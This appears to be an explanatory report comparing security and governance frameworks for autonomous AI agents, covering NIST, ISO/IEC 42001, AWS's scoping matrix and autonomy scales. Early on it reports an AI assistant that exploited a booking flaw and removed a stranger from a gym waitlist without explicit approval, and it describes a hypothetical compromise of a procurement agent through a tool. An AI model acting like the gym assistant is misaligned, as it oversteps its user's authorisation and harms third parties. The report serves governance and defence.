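# How industry security frameworks treat transparency and governance of autonomous AI

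## What are these frameworks, and who writes them?

Security and governance frameworks for AI are published sets of recommendations, controls or levels that organisations use to decide what an AI system may do and who is responsible for it. Cloud companies, industry associations, standards bodies and government agencies all write them. The frameworks are voluntary unless a law, contract or certificate makes them binding. Since late 2025, many issuers have turned to AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by choosing and taking actions through software tools, often over many steps. Most texts on agents are about a year old or younger, and several issuers are still revising theirs.

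### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot asked how to get into a full fitness class might suggest phoning the gym, and the person decides whether to do so. In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported on an AI agent that acted on a similar request itself. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), a man's AI assistant found a flaw in a gym's booking system and booked him into classes months beyond the normal limit. When he then asked it to move him up a waiting list, it discovered that nothing stopped one user from cancelling another's place, and it removed a stranger from the list. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reports that the software checked whether users had authority to book a class or join a queue, but not whether they had authority to remove someone from one.

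There was no outside attacker. A customer made an ordinary request, and the agent found a way to fulfil it that he had not thought of. The day after the ABC's report, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government agency responsible for Australia's cyber security, noted that the user had never explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it. The directorate calls this kind of behaviour specification gaming, which means taking a shortcut that technically achieves the goal but conflicts with what the user meant.

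The episode was possible because of two properties that *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), calls agency and autonomy. Agency is the range of actions a system has the permission and the means to take. Autonomy is how far it decides and acts without a person stepping in. The gym assistant had enough agency to alter bookings and enough autonomy to do so without asking. An agent that can change many systems but must wait for a person's approval each time has a lot of agency and very little autonomy. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), makes nearly the same distinction but uses the term "action-space" instead of agency.

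### Why security teams write about governance

AWS argues that a security failure in a plain language model stays small because a compromised exchange affects only one request and one response. An agent keeps a memory between sessions and connects to other systems, so a compromised agent could carry out unauthorised transactions for a long time before anyone notices. How much damage it can do depends on decisions that engineers seldom make alone: which systems it may reach, who has to approve a payment, and how often somebody reviews those permissions.

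The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five other national cyber security agencies, two from the United States and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The paper describes an invented case in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only once, when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action carries a trusted identity. Only the compromise of the tool is a break-in, and the rest is a failure of management, because the organisation gave the agent too much access and never reviewed it after deployment.

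The agencies conclude that organisations should deal with AI within their existing cyber security frameworks, because AI systems are IT systems and face many of the same threats. They also concede that governance built for human staff does not always carry over to agents. AWS called for "fundamentally different security approaches" in its post on the scoping matrix. Its later post, *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, holds that agents need only an extension of existing practice, not a new security paradigm. The practical advice in the two posts differs less than these statements do, since both keep the ordinary controls and add closer supervision of the agent's behaviour.

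### Control, transparency, accountability, oversight

A control is a specific technical or organisational safeguard that someone can put in place and check. In the gym's case, a technical control could be a check in the booking software that stops anyone from removing another person from a queue. An organisational control could be a company rule that a named manager reviews an agent's permissions every quarter. IMDA singles out three types for agents: access controls, guardrails that monitor and constrain behaviour, and human approvals. Catalogues often list "control objectives", which are the results that safeguards should achieve, and leave the organisation to decide how to achieve them.

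Transparency means making a system's nature, actions and failures known, and the word tells a reader very little until somebody adds to whom. There are at least five audiences, and they need different things:

- The operator, who runs the agent, needs to see what it is doing in time to step in.
- The customer, who buys the agent or a service built on it, needs to know beforehand what it can do and which data it can reach.
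- The auditor needs records that the agent had no chance to alter. AWS compares this with the rule that employees may not edit their own audit logs.
- The affected person is on the receiving end of an action and may not know that an agent exists.
- The public learns of agents and their failures through registries, incident reports and the press.

The gym's customer was also the assistant's operator, and he got a full account. The assistant gave him the stranger's user identifier and explained that the stranger would have to rejoin at the back of the queue. The Next Web reports that nobody appears to have contacted the stranger. The public learned of the matter from the ABC. The booking-software company told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters.

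Well-run deployments can be uneven in the same way. The software company Workday contributed a case study to Singapore's framework on its agents for recruitment and other personnel work. Staff who use the agents see a notice that the tool runs on AI, get factsheets on what it can and cannot do, and receive the reasoning behind its recommendations on candidates. The case study does not cover what candidates learn about the agent's part in a rejection.

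Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must answer for what a system does. Good records help but are not enough, since a log can show that an agent deleted a booking without showing who must put things right. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry, MDDI, stresses that humans are ultimately accountable. IMDA adds that this is difficult because several parties build and run an agent, which spreads responsibility thinly among them.

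Human oversight is people's ability to understand, approve, correct or stop a system's actions. "Human in the loop" is narrower and means that a person must approve an action before the system carries it out. Someone who watches a dashboard with a stop button also has oversight, but isn't in the loop. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which advises Australian government bodies on technology, says human oversight maintains accountability for outcomes. That seems right only where people actually exercise the oversight. AWS warns that if every action needs approval, reviewers approve by reflex, and people "placed in a position to fail" bear the liability.

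### Four kinds of text

Providers, the companies that sell the technology, publish their own guidance and can change it at any time. AWS offers customers a matrix, which it calls a "mental model", for working out which of four classes an agent belongs to and which safeguards suit that class. Google has published an introduction to its approach to secure agents, and Microsoft has published an open-source toolkit for governing agents while they run.

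Industry bodies publish control catalogues, which set out what to put in place, and threat lists, which describe what can go wrong. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry-led non-profit, maintains the AI Controls Matrix (AICM), a catalogue of 247 control objectives in 18 domains with a questionnaire of 320 questions. OWASP, a non-profit long known for its rankings of weaknesses in web software, publishes a list of the top ten risks for applications that use agents. The Coalition for Secure AI, an alliance of technology companies, writes shared security guidance.

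Formal standards go through a fixed procedure of drafting and comment. ISO/IEC 42001, from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, is a management-system standard. It sets requirements for how an organisation governs its AI, and an outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary frameworks for managing risk. It fits loosely among the formal standards bodies because it is a government agency and issues no certificates for its AI framework.

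Government advice, finally, tells organisations what public authorities consider prudent. The six agencies' document belongs here and so does Singapore's framework.

Figures published by the CSA show that these frameworks differ in kind. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) compares the CSA's 247 objectives with other texts. ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 145 of them and misses 5, while NIST's AI framework and its generative AI supplement together fully cover 18 and miss 110. Bregkou explains that NIST's gap is intended, because NIST writes about risk and leaves infrastructure security to companion documents. She also treats the gaps in AIUC-1, a certification scheme for agents that misses 104 objectives, as intended. Yet she rates AIUC-1's alignment "High" and NIST's "Lower", because AIUC-1, like the CSA's matrix, is a set of security controls. The ratings therefore measure similarity to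 the CSA's matrix, not which text is better, and the comparison leaves out anything in the other texts that the matrix lacks.

| Document | Issuer | First issued | Current version | Written for | Certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix | AWS | 21 Nov 2025 | No version number | Organisations deploying agents | No |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP | Dec 2025 | 2026 edition | Developers and security teams | No |
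| AI Controls Matrix | CSA | 9 July 2025 | 1.1 (June 2026) | Model, cloud, application and orchestration providers; AI customers | Yes, STAR for AI |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC, a private company | 2025 | Q2 2026 edition (the one the CSA compared) | Companies selling or using agents | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | 2023 | 2023 edition | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Yes |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | 2023 | 1.0, with a 2024 supplement on generative AI | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | No |
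| Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | IMDA | 22 Jan 2026 | 1.5 (20 May 2026, updated 5 June) | Organisations deploying agents | No |
| Careful adoption of agentic AI services | Six national agencies | 1 May 2026 | No version number | Government, critical infrastructure, industry | No |

Version numbers are worth checking before anyone relies on a quotation. Virtualization Review's *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push*, an article on the alliance's announcements of 29 April 2026, still listed 243 objectives for the AICM. By 26 June, version 1.1 was out, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). AWS's matrix has been more stable. In July 2026, the company's reference page for it, *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, had the same four classes as the post that AWS News' *The Agentic AI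 Security Scoping Matrix* (2025) dates to 21 November 2025.

The certificates also depend on one another. STAR for AI, the CSA's assurance programme, starts with a self-assessment, and its Level 2 requires third-party certification to ISO/IEC 42001.

### The issuers and their interests

AWS sells a platform for building agents. In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked industry how to secure such systems, and AWS responded. Its post on the four principles summarises that response, then names the AWS product or feature that supplies each necessary building block. The central argument is that an organisation should enforce limits outside the model, because hostile text can override instructions given to the model. That argument can be judged without regard to AWS's commercial interest. More suspicion is warranted when AWS writes that even a conservative analysis will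 find that the benefits of agents clearly outweigh the risks in many domains. It offers rapid adoption as confirmation, which is weak evidence about risk.

The six agencies don't sell AI agents, and they are much more cautious. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including getting rid of low-value processes, which a vendor would be unlikely to recommend. But security agencies have their own bias towards caution, because they take the blame for breaches and get little credit for productivity.

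Cloud companies and AI developers also take part in the industry bodies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Safety Initiative as partners when it was set up in December 2023, according to Redmondmag's *AI Safety Initiative Formed by the Cloud Security Alliance* (2023). Academics and government agencies also took part, and more than 1,500 experts joined the initiative's working groups. The CSAI Foundation, the alliance's newer offshoot for AI security, has an executive advisory committee of independent experts and people from AI labs, cloud providers and government. The data-security company Rubrik is the lead benefactor of one of the foundation's centres. On its working-group page, the alliance directs firms that want to become "Premier AI Safety Ambassadors" to a sales address.

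Some of the alliance's research also has a commercial sponsor. *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the security company Token Security commissioned the alliance's survey of 418 IT and security professionals, which found that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents in their IT environments. The philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving provides funding for the alliance's work on controls for catastrophic risks.

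Governments consult the same companies. IMDA took in feedback from more than 60 companies for version 1.5 of its framework. It thanks AWS, Google and Microsoft among many others, and lists the AWS matrix first in its further reading. AWS points out that OWASP and the Coalition for Secure AI refer to an earlier matrix of its own. This consultation is useful because the companies that run agents are the first to see them fail and can supply case studies that officials could not write. But when a provider, an industry body and a government recommend the same thing, their recommendations can't be counted as three independent judgements, because the same people may have contributed to each.

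### The CSA's unofficial papers

The Cloud Security Alliance's research site also hosts AI-assisted papers that it marks as unofficial. The alliance has not adopted them as its position, and they do not have the standing of the AICM, which a working group maintains and the alliance releases under a version number.

The label is easily lost when other people cite the papers. IMDA's further reading lists one of them, an April 2026 research note called *The AI Agent Governance Gap*, under the alliance's name and next to the alliance's other publications, without marking the difference. In the same list, "CSA" stands for the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore rather than the alliance, so the "Draft Addendum on Securing Agentic AI" listed under those initials is a government text.

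## What do NIST and ISO ask of any AI system, and what are they adding for agents?

Much of the newer advice on agents draws on two general texts from 2023, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001. They give an organisation a way to manage the risks of any AI system, but neither grades autonomy or has a chapter on agents. A fair test of both is to apply them to an agent that works unsupervised for hours.

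### NIST's four functions

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. As an example, suppose the owner of the six security agencies' hypothetical procurement agent now leaves it to work overnight.

Under Govern, the company sets its policy on AI, decides who is responsible for the agent and keeps an inventory of its AI systems. Under Map, it works out what the agent is for, whom it can affect and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests and monitors the agent to see how serious those risks are. Under Manage, it decides which risks to reduce and which to accept, and prepares for failures. Govern applies continuously across the whole organisation, while the company can apply the other three to a single system at one stage of its life.

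The functions are divided into 72 subcategories, each a sentence or two describing something the organisation should have in place. A companion Playbook suggests actions and questions for each subcategory.

NIST lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is ready to bear to reach its goals, subject to any applicable law or sector rules. Where no such rules exist, organisations should "define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves. NIST concedes that there may be settings where a risk framework "is not yet readily applicable" while disputes about tolerance remain unresolved. But if a system presents unacceptable risk, for example because severe harm is already occurring, NIST says development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk.

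### What NIST says about autonomy

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework says very little about autonomy. Its definition of an AI system says these systems "are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". An appendix adds that arrangements between people and AI range from fully autonomous to fully manual, and that some systems, such as a model that improves video compression, may need no human oversight. NIST attaches no extra duties to systems at the autonomous end of that range.

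The demands in NIST's framework rise with the consequences of a system's use, not with its autonomy. Where life or liberty is at stake, developers and deployers should consider adjusting their transparency and accountability practices in proportion. This is defensible, since a very autonomous system that can only sort photographs does little harm. But NIST defines risk as how likely an event is combined with how bad it would be, and autonomy can raise both, because a mistake has more time to grow and fewer people are around to catch it. The framework leaves organisations to make this connection between autonomy and risk themselves.

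NIST suggests that systems designed to interact only with other computer systems, and trained on non-sensitive data, may deserve lower priority at first. An owner who reads only that advice could wrongly apply it to a procurement agent, which spends most of its night exchanging data with other software. NIST's other criteria would put the agent near the top of the list, because its outputs affect people and it handles sensitive records. NIST also warns that systems that never interact with people can still have social consequences downstream.

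### Accountable and transparent

NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. In its diagram, NIST sets one of them, "accountable and transparent", alongside all the others because it bears on each. NIST writes that "accountability presupposes transparency." The information disclosed should cover design decisions, training data, intended uses, and who decided to deploy the system and when.

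NIST defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people interacting with it, whether or not they know they are doing so. This covers a customer who doesn't realise she is chatting with a machine. It is less help to the stranger in the gym queue, who never interacted with the assistant. NIST also says that people often need transparency to get redress for harmful outputs, and a subcategory under Manage calls for telling affected communities about incidents. In the gym's case, it is hard to say who should have done this, because the assistant's user was a private person without a risk-management programme and the booking company didn't run the agent.

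NIST says that a transparent system may still be inaccurate, insecure or unfair, but that it is difficult to tell whether an opaque one is. It also says that measures to improve transparency should take account of their cost and the need to protect proprietary information. That is reasonable, but it gives suppliers a respectable reason not to answer customers' questions.

### Roles and oversight, tested overnight

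Several subcategories in NIST's tables cover people's roles and responsibilities. Govern 2.1 calls for documented roles and lines of communication that are clear to everyone involved, and Govern 2.3 calls for executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. Govern 3.2 calls for policies that distinguish the roles of people who work with AI systems from those of people who oversee them. Map 3.5 calls for the organisation to define, assess and document its processes for human oversight. Manage 2.4 covers mechanisms for overriding or switching off a system whose performance departs from its intended use, and the people assigned to use them.

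NIST comes closest to describing an agent in its explanation of Map 3.5, which myctrl.tools' *MAP-3.5* reproduces. There, NIST says that computer systems have moved from supporting human decisions to "automated decision making with limited input from humans". In the Playbook, NIST asks organisations to document who is responsible for the AI's decisions and whether those people know "the intended uses and limitations of the analytic". "Analytic" suggests a tool that reports its findings to a person, so the question fits less well when the tool also acts on those findings, for example by sending a payment.

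The procurement company could satisfy all of this with a two-page document saying that the head of purchasing owns the agent, a clerk reads its log at eight each morning, and the IT desk can switch it off. The company would then have defined and documented its oversight, and could assess it once a year, but the agent could still approve payments for ten hours before anyone checked the log.

The subcategories don't specify how long an agent may run between checks, which actions must wait for a person, or how quickly a stop must take effect. NIST says transparency should cover, for example, notifying an operator when a harmful outcome is detected, but the company decides whether that means an immediate phone call or a line in the log. Govern 1.5 calls for ongoing monitoring and periodic review of the risk-management process, but the organisation determines how often. In the agencies' story,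 the owner evaluated the agent's permissions only once, which would fall short of Govern 1.5. An annual review might satisfy it, but the attacker needed much less than a year.

NIST's framework is flexible enough that two companies can both truthfully say they follow it while running the same agent in very different ways. A stricter framework would have problems too, because an approval rule that suits a payments agent would make no sense for one that files photographs. NIST warns that using the framework will not by itself create accountability mechanisms or the right incentives, which depend on commitment from senior people.

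### The 2024 supplement and the unfinished revision

NIST has finished only one addition for newer models, the Generative AI Profile, which is dated 26 July 2024 on the project's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. The profile lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens, including confident false statements and people's tendency to trust a machine too much, and matches suggested actions to the framework's four functions. It focuses mainly on content that a model produces and a person then reads. It is now mostly of historical interest for agents, though organisations still use it because nothing has replaced it.

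NIST is also revising the main framework but has not published a completion date. According to a notice on the web edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. None of those changes concerns agents, though the revised framework may cover agents too. NIST will update the Playbook after the framework, according to its *Govern* page.

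### ISO/IEC 42001

NIST describes good outcomes and lets organisations choose among them. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements that an organisation must meet to claim conformity. It is a management-system standard, like ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security.

The organisation first writes down which of its activities and AI systems the standard will apply to. It then needs an AI policy, objectives, a risk assessment and a plan for treating the risks it finds. It also has to keep records of staff competence, monitoring, internal audits, management reviews and corrections after something goes wrong. NIST's framework overlaps a good deal with these requirements. For example, in its crosswalk to the final draft of the ISO standard, NIST matches the periodic review described in Govern 1.5 with the clauses on carrying out risk assessment, risk treatment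 and impact assessment.

The match is looser in other places, such as Govern 1.6, which covers the inventory of AI systems. There, NIST points to ISO's guidance on documenting data, tools, computing resources and staff. That guidance covers what goes into a system the organisation already knows about. An inventory should also find systems it doesn't know about, which is the pressing problem if unknown agents are as common as the Cloud Security Alliance's sponsored survey suggests.

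The impact assessment is probably the part of ISO/IEC 42001 that benefits people outside the organisation most. An ordinary risk assessment can stop at the organisation's own losses, but here the organisation must also consider what a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and society. It must record the result and repeat the assessment at planned intervals or when it proposes a significant change. A company that offered a booking agent would have to consider how the agent could affect other people trying to book. It would not have to show them the assessment, because the standard only allows for sharing the result with interested parties where appropriate.

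Annex A then lists 38 controls. The organisation compares its own safeguards with the list and records in a "statement of applicability" which controls it uses and why it has left any out. These are the ones that matter most for transparency and accountability:

- On roles, the organisation defines and allocates responsibilities for AI, gives staff a way to report concerns, and divides responsibilities between itself and its suppliers, partners and customers.
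- On information for interested parties, it provides users with documentation and plans how to tell them about incidents. It also gives anyone affected a way to report harm, and records what it is obliged to tell others.
- On event logs, it decides at which stages of a system's life to keep them. It must keep them at least while the system is in use.

In the gym example, the second group gives the stranger a place to complain but doesn't require anyone to tell him about the incident. The plan for communicating incidents covers only users of the system, and he wasn't one.

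The logging control works better for the overnight agent, because its owner can't simply leave the log switched off. But the control doesn't specify how detailed the log must be. ISO's guidance suggests recording such details as the date and time of each use, which suits a system that someone consults and then leaves alone. For an agent, a single use may last all night and contain thousands of actions, and an entry for the start of the run would reveal almost nothing about them. A sensible organisation would log each action, and an auditor might well press for it.

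As for autonomy, an annex of possible risk sources lists the level of automation and notes that it can affect safety, fairness and security. The organisation decides what level is acceptable.

### Why the certificate is not about the agent

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that an outside auditor found a working management system within the stated scope. The auditor checks whether the company assessed the procurement agent's risks, chose controls, assigned an owner and acted on its own findings, and may use the agent's records as evidence. The standard contains no test that the agent has to pass, such as refusing a forged instruction or stopping within a minute.

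So a company can hold a valid certificate while one of its agents misbehaves, provided that the management system is sound and the company deals with the failure. This is normal for such standards, as a factory with an ISO 9001 certificate still produces some faulty goods. But the arrangement works less well for agents, because their behaviour can change when a supplier updates the model or somebody connects a new tool. The management system should catch such changes, but whether it does so before the next overnight run depends on which changes the company counts as significant.

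A buyer who sees the certificate should therefore ask for the scope and the statement of applicability, and check whether they cover the agent on offer. Even if they do, the buyer will have learned only about the seller's diligence, and will need separate evidence about the agent itself, such as test results.

### NIST's agent initiative, and a change of name

NIST began its public work on standards for agents on 17 February 2026. Its announcement, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, starts from the observation that agents "can now work autonomously for hours", a situation that NIST's 2023 framework addresses in little detail. The initiative covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents and other software work together, and research into agent security and identity.

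NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) will produce voluntary guidelines. NIST's announcement cites concerns about a "fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption" and speaks of "cementing U.S. dominance" in the technology. NIST treats security mainly as a condition for people to trust and use agents. This doesn't make the technical work worse, but it is a different starting point from that of the six security agencies, which would rather organisations kept agents away from sensitive tasks.

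The first months produced mostly requests for input. The centre in charge had already asked industry in January how to secure agents, which is the request that AWS answered. A concept paper from NIST (2026) on agent identity was open for comment until 2 April. In May, GovCIO's *As agentic AI emerges, NIST rethinks how standards keep up* (2026) reported on a project to lower the barriers to using agents in health care, finance and education.

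That centre has had three names, which makes its papers hard to search for. It was first the US AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) from ANSI, which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States. Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change follows from Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, under which NIST is changing its terms, according to its *Super intelligence* page. "SI agents" in NIST's recent pages means the same as "AI agents" in its older ones, and the label implies nothing about how capable the agents are.

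Some accounts of the initiative mention a planned "AI Agent Interoperability Profile", which the website Meta Intelligence says is due in the fourth quarter of 2026. The evidence for it is weak, so it would be unwise to plan around it. The profile appears neither in NIST's announcement nor in its list of AI news on 5 December 2026. Meta Intelligence also lists the initiative's pillars as interoperability, security, and testing and evaluation, which are not the three that NIST announced.

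### The security overlays

The overlays are more concrete. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, such as access enforcement and event logging, for all kinds of computer systems. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of use. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and extra guidance, made by tailoring a standard baseline.

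NIST's concept paper, published in August 2025, proposed five overlays, one each for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and AI developers. The trade publication DHInsights describes the single-agent case as office copilots and coding assistants that can act on their own within a company's systems. The multi-agent case covers agents that coordinate on longer workflows.

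Only the overlay for predictive AI has any published content, and that content is an outline. In it, NIST (2026) applies the control on least privilege, the principle that nobody should have more access than the job requires, to models and data pipelines as well as to human users. Each entry is to show when in a system's life the control applies and which known attacks it addresses. NIST assumes that the organisation already has a cyber security programme and the catalogue's "moderate" baseline of controls.

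An agent version in the same format could answer some of the questions the 2023 framework leaves open, such as what least privilege means for a procurement agent that reads contracts during the day and pays suppliers at night. The existing catalogue may already contain much of the answer. For example, its access enforcement control, AC-03, is meant to prevent the flaw in the gym's booking software. This supports the six agencies' view that ordinary cyber security covers a good part of the problem.

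The overlays will not cover everything. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the project's page, gives their purpose as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. An agent can preserve all three and still make a purchase that nobody wanted. The overlays will also be optional for most organisations. NIST writes that the AI overlays and the Playbook are there for "borrowing as many – or as few – suggestions as apply".

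### What was out by December 2026

The overlays are late. NIST first aimed to issue a draft early in the US fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January it moved the target for the overview volume and the predictive overlay to the fiscal year's third quarter, which ended on 30 June. When NIST updated the project page on 20 October, the newest document was still the January outline. The agent volume never had its own deadline, so it isn't overdue, but it is planned to come last, after the volumes that are. NIST planned to finish the whole series in 2027, "pending available resources".

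| NIST work | What NIST planned | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revised AI Risk Management Framework | No date | In progress |
| Agent identity concept paper | Comments by 2 April 2026 | Comment period over |
| Overlay overview and predictive AI overlay (IR 8605 and 8605A) | Drafts by 30 June 2026 | Late; outline of January 2026 only |
| Single-agent and multi-agent overlays (IR 8605D) | Last in the series, final in 2027 | Proposed, no draft listed |
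| Catalogue of attacks on agents (SP 2400-102e2026) | Comments by 18 December 2026 | Draft out since 9 November |
| Agent interoperability profile | None in NIST's announcement | Not in NIST's news list |

The catalogue of attacks, released as a draft (NIST, 2026), is the most substantial NIST text on agents so far. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, lists countermeasures, and has a separate index for agents. It will give later standards a common vocabulary. Because it covers attacks, it is less useful for cases like the gym, where the agent did the damage while serving its own user.

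NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) does cover accidents of that kind. The bulletin announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants. The report covers harm from malfunction and "unintended actions" as well as attacks. One task it leaves for later is clarifying who is responsible for what among model developers, deployers and users. The centre's October practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation belong with the rules on reporting.

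ISO and IEC are supplementing ISO/IEC 42001 rather than rewriting it. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on impact assessments. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification, covers the controllability of automated AI systems, including how a person regains control and how much effort that takes. Whoever stops the overnight agent, for example, has to work out which payments are half finished. In 2025 the joint committee was also drafting standards on human oversight (ISO/IEC 42105) and logging (ISO/IEC 24970), which, like the two published documents, are for AI systems in general.

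The committee's vocabulary may confuse people who read these texts alongside the newer ones on agents. ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 standard for AI terms, reserves "autonomous" for a system that can change its own goal or intended area of use without outside intervention or oversight. By that definition, a procurement agent that works all night on an assigned task is highly automated but not autonomous. AWS would call the same agent highly autonomous because nobody steps in while it works.

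## How do the frameworks grade autonomy?

Several frameworks sort agents into numbered levels of autonomy, because terms like "highly automated" or "highly autonomous" don't specify which safeguards an agent needs. The idea is much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for ranking a company's own agents by risk, traces it to a ten-level scale that the researchers Sheridan and Verplank developed for remotely operated undersea machines. The best-known modern example is SAE J3016, the scale that car makers and regulators use for self-driving vehicles.

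### One calendar agent in four scopes

The matrix that AWS published on 21 November 2025 has four classes, which the company calls scopes. AWS illustrates all four with an agent that helps an employee arrange a meeting:

- Scope 1, no agency: The employee asks for a time, and the agent searches the calendars and suggests the best slots. It can't change anything, so the employee books the meeting by hand.
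- Scope 2, prescribed agency: The agent suggests a slot and offers to send the invitation. It sends it only if the employee approves.
- Scope 3, supervised agency: The employee still makes the request, but the agent chooses the best slot and books it without asking. It may ask for guidance along the way, and can carry on without an answer.
- Scope 4, full agency: Nobody makes a request. Another AI tool summarises a video meeting, and the calendar agent finds in the summary that six people agreed to a whiteboard session on Friday. It books a slot for all six.

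At Scope 2 the agent gains the ability to change a calendar, at Scope 3 it no longer needs approval, and at Scope 4 it no longer needs anyone to start it. The gym assistant belongs in Scope 3 because its user made a request and it then acted without checking with him. The overnight procurement agent is in Scope 3 if a buyer starts it each evening and in Scope 4 if falling stock triggers it, even if it makes the same payments in both cases.

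### Agency and autonomy rise together

AWS separates what an agent can do (agency) from how independently it acts (autonomy) because the two need different safeguards. Boundaries and permissions limit agency, while oversight and behaviour monitoring limit autonomy. The two can differ, but AWS's table rates both as "none" at Scope 1, "limited" at Scope 2, "high" at Scope 3 and "full" at Scope 4.

Some agents therefore don't fit any scope well. For example, an agent might be able to change every system in a company but need a person's approval for each action. Its access suggests Scope 3 or 4, but AWS assumes that agents in those scopes act alone. Scope 2 is the more natural choice because approval defines it. However, AWS assumes that agents in Scope 2 have limited agency, so the label wouldn't reflect how much damage one careless approval could do.

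The calendar example has the same problem. Between Scopes 3 and 4, the agent's only new capability is access to meeting summaries, and it still only books meetings, but in the table its agency rises to "comprehensive system access". Part of the problem is that AWS also describes full agency as the freedom to work out how to reach a goal, which sounds more like autonomy.

Less than a month after AWS published the matrix, Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, criticised it for merging the two dimensions. His examples include a fraud-detection agent that monitors millions of transactions a day on its own initiative but can't block any of them. It is too independent for Scope 1, where a person starts every task, and has too little power for Scope 4. Huang also considers "no agency" a misleading name for Scope 1. A read-only agent still decides which records to search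 and how to combine them, and it can expose personal data in the process.

Huang proposes a nine-cell grid. One axis is whether the agent can read data, write it or do both, and the other is whether its independence is low, medium or high. Huang scores each axis from one to three and multiplies the scores to measure risk. An agent that has wide powers but needs constant approval has its own cell.

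But an agent's ability to read and write is a crude measure of its power. The Scope 4 calendar agent does both without approval, so it scores nine, the maximum and the same score as an agent that can suspend accounts and cut computers off from the network during a cyberattack. Huang does tell organisations to also consider the importance of the systems and the sensitivity of the data. His formula also contradicts his argument. He considers the fraud agent less risky than an agent that changes data only with approval, but the fraud agent scores three and the other scores two.

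*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) grades an agent's independence from A0 to A4, separately from the actions it is permitted to take. At A2, an agent can carry out a consequential action only after human approval or an equivalent outside confirmation, no matter how many kinds of action its permissions cover.

### Six levels modelled on cars

*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 28 January 2026) proposes a longer scale. Its main model is SAE J3016, the scale for driving automation, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). A Level 2 car, for example, can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver has to keep watching the road. Regulators, manufacturers and insurers all know what each level means. Reavis, the co-founder and chief executive of the CSA, wants the same for AI, where "agent" can refer to a chatbot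 that drafts replies or to a system that changes live software without approval.

His six levels are:

- Level 0, no autonomy: The AI informs or advises, and people carry out every action.
- Level 1, assisted: The AI proposes an action and carries it out once a person approves.
- Level 2, supervised: A person approves a plan or a batch of actions, and the AI then works through it. A developer might approve a plan to reorganise a program, for instance, and leave the AI to make dozens of changes.
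- Level 3, conditional: The AI decides for itself within fixed limits and refers everything else to a person. It might approve expenses of up to $1,000.
- Level 4, high autonomy: The AI works across a broad area, such as a company's cloud capacity, while people watch for anomalies.
- Level 5, full autonomy: The AI can set its own goals and perhaps modify its own behaviour.

Reavis called the idea "an invitation to a conversation rather than a finished proposal". He wasn't sure it was worth developing, and asked whether three levels might work as well as six.

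The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) appears not to have adopted his scale. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), which the CSA published on the same blog five days after his post, uses a different scale with four levels named after jobs. An Intern agent reads and reports. A Junior agent recommends actions and carries them out only after approval. A Senior agent acts within set guardrails and notifies people afterwards. A Principal agent runs an approved area of work on its own, escalating only unusual cases.

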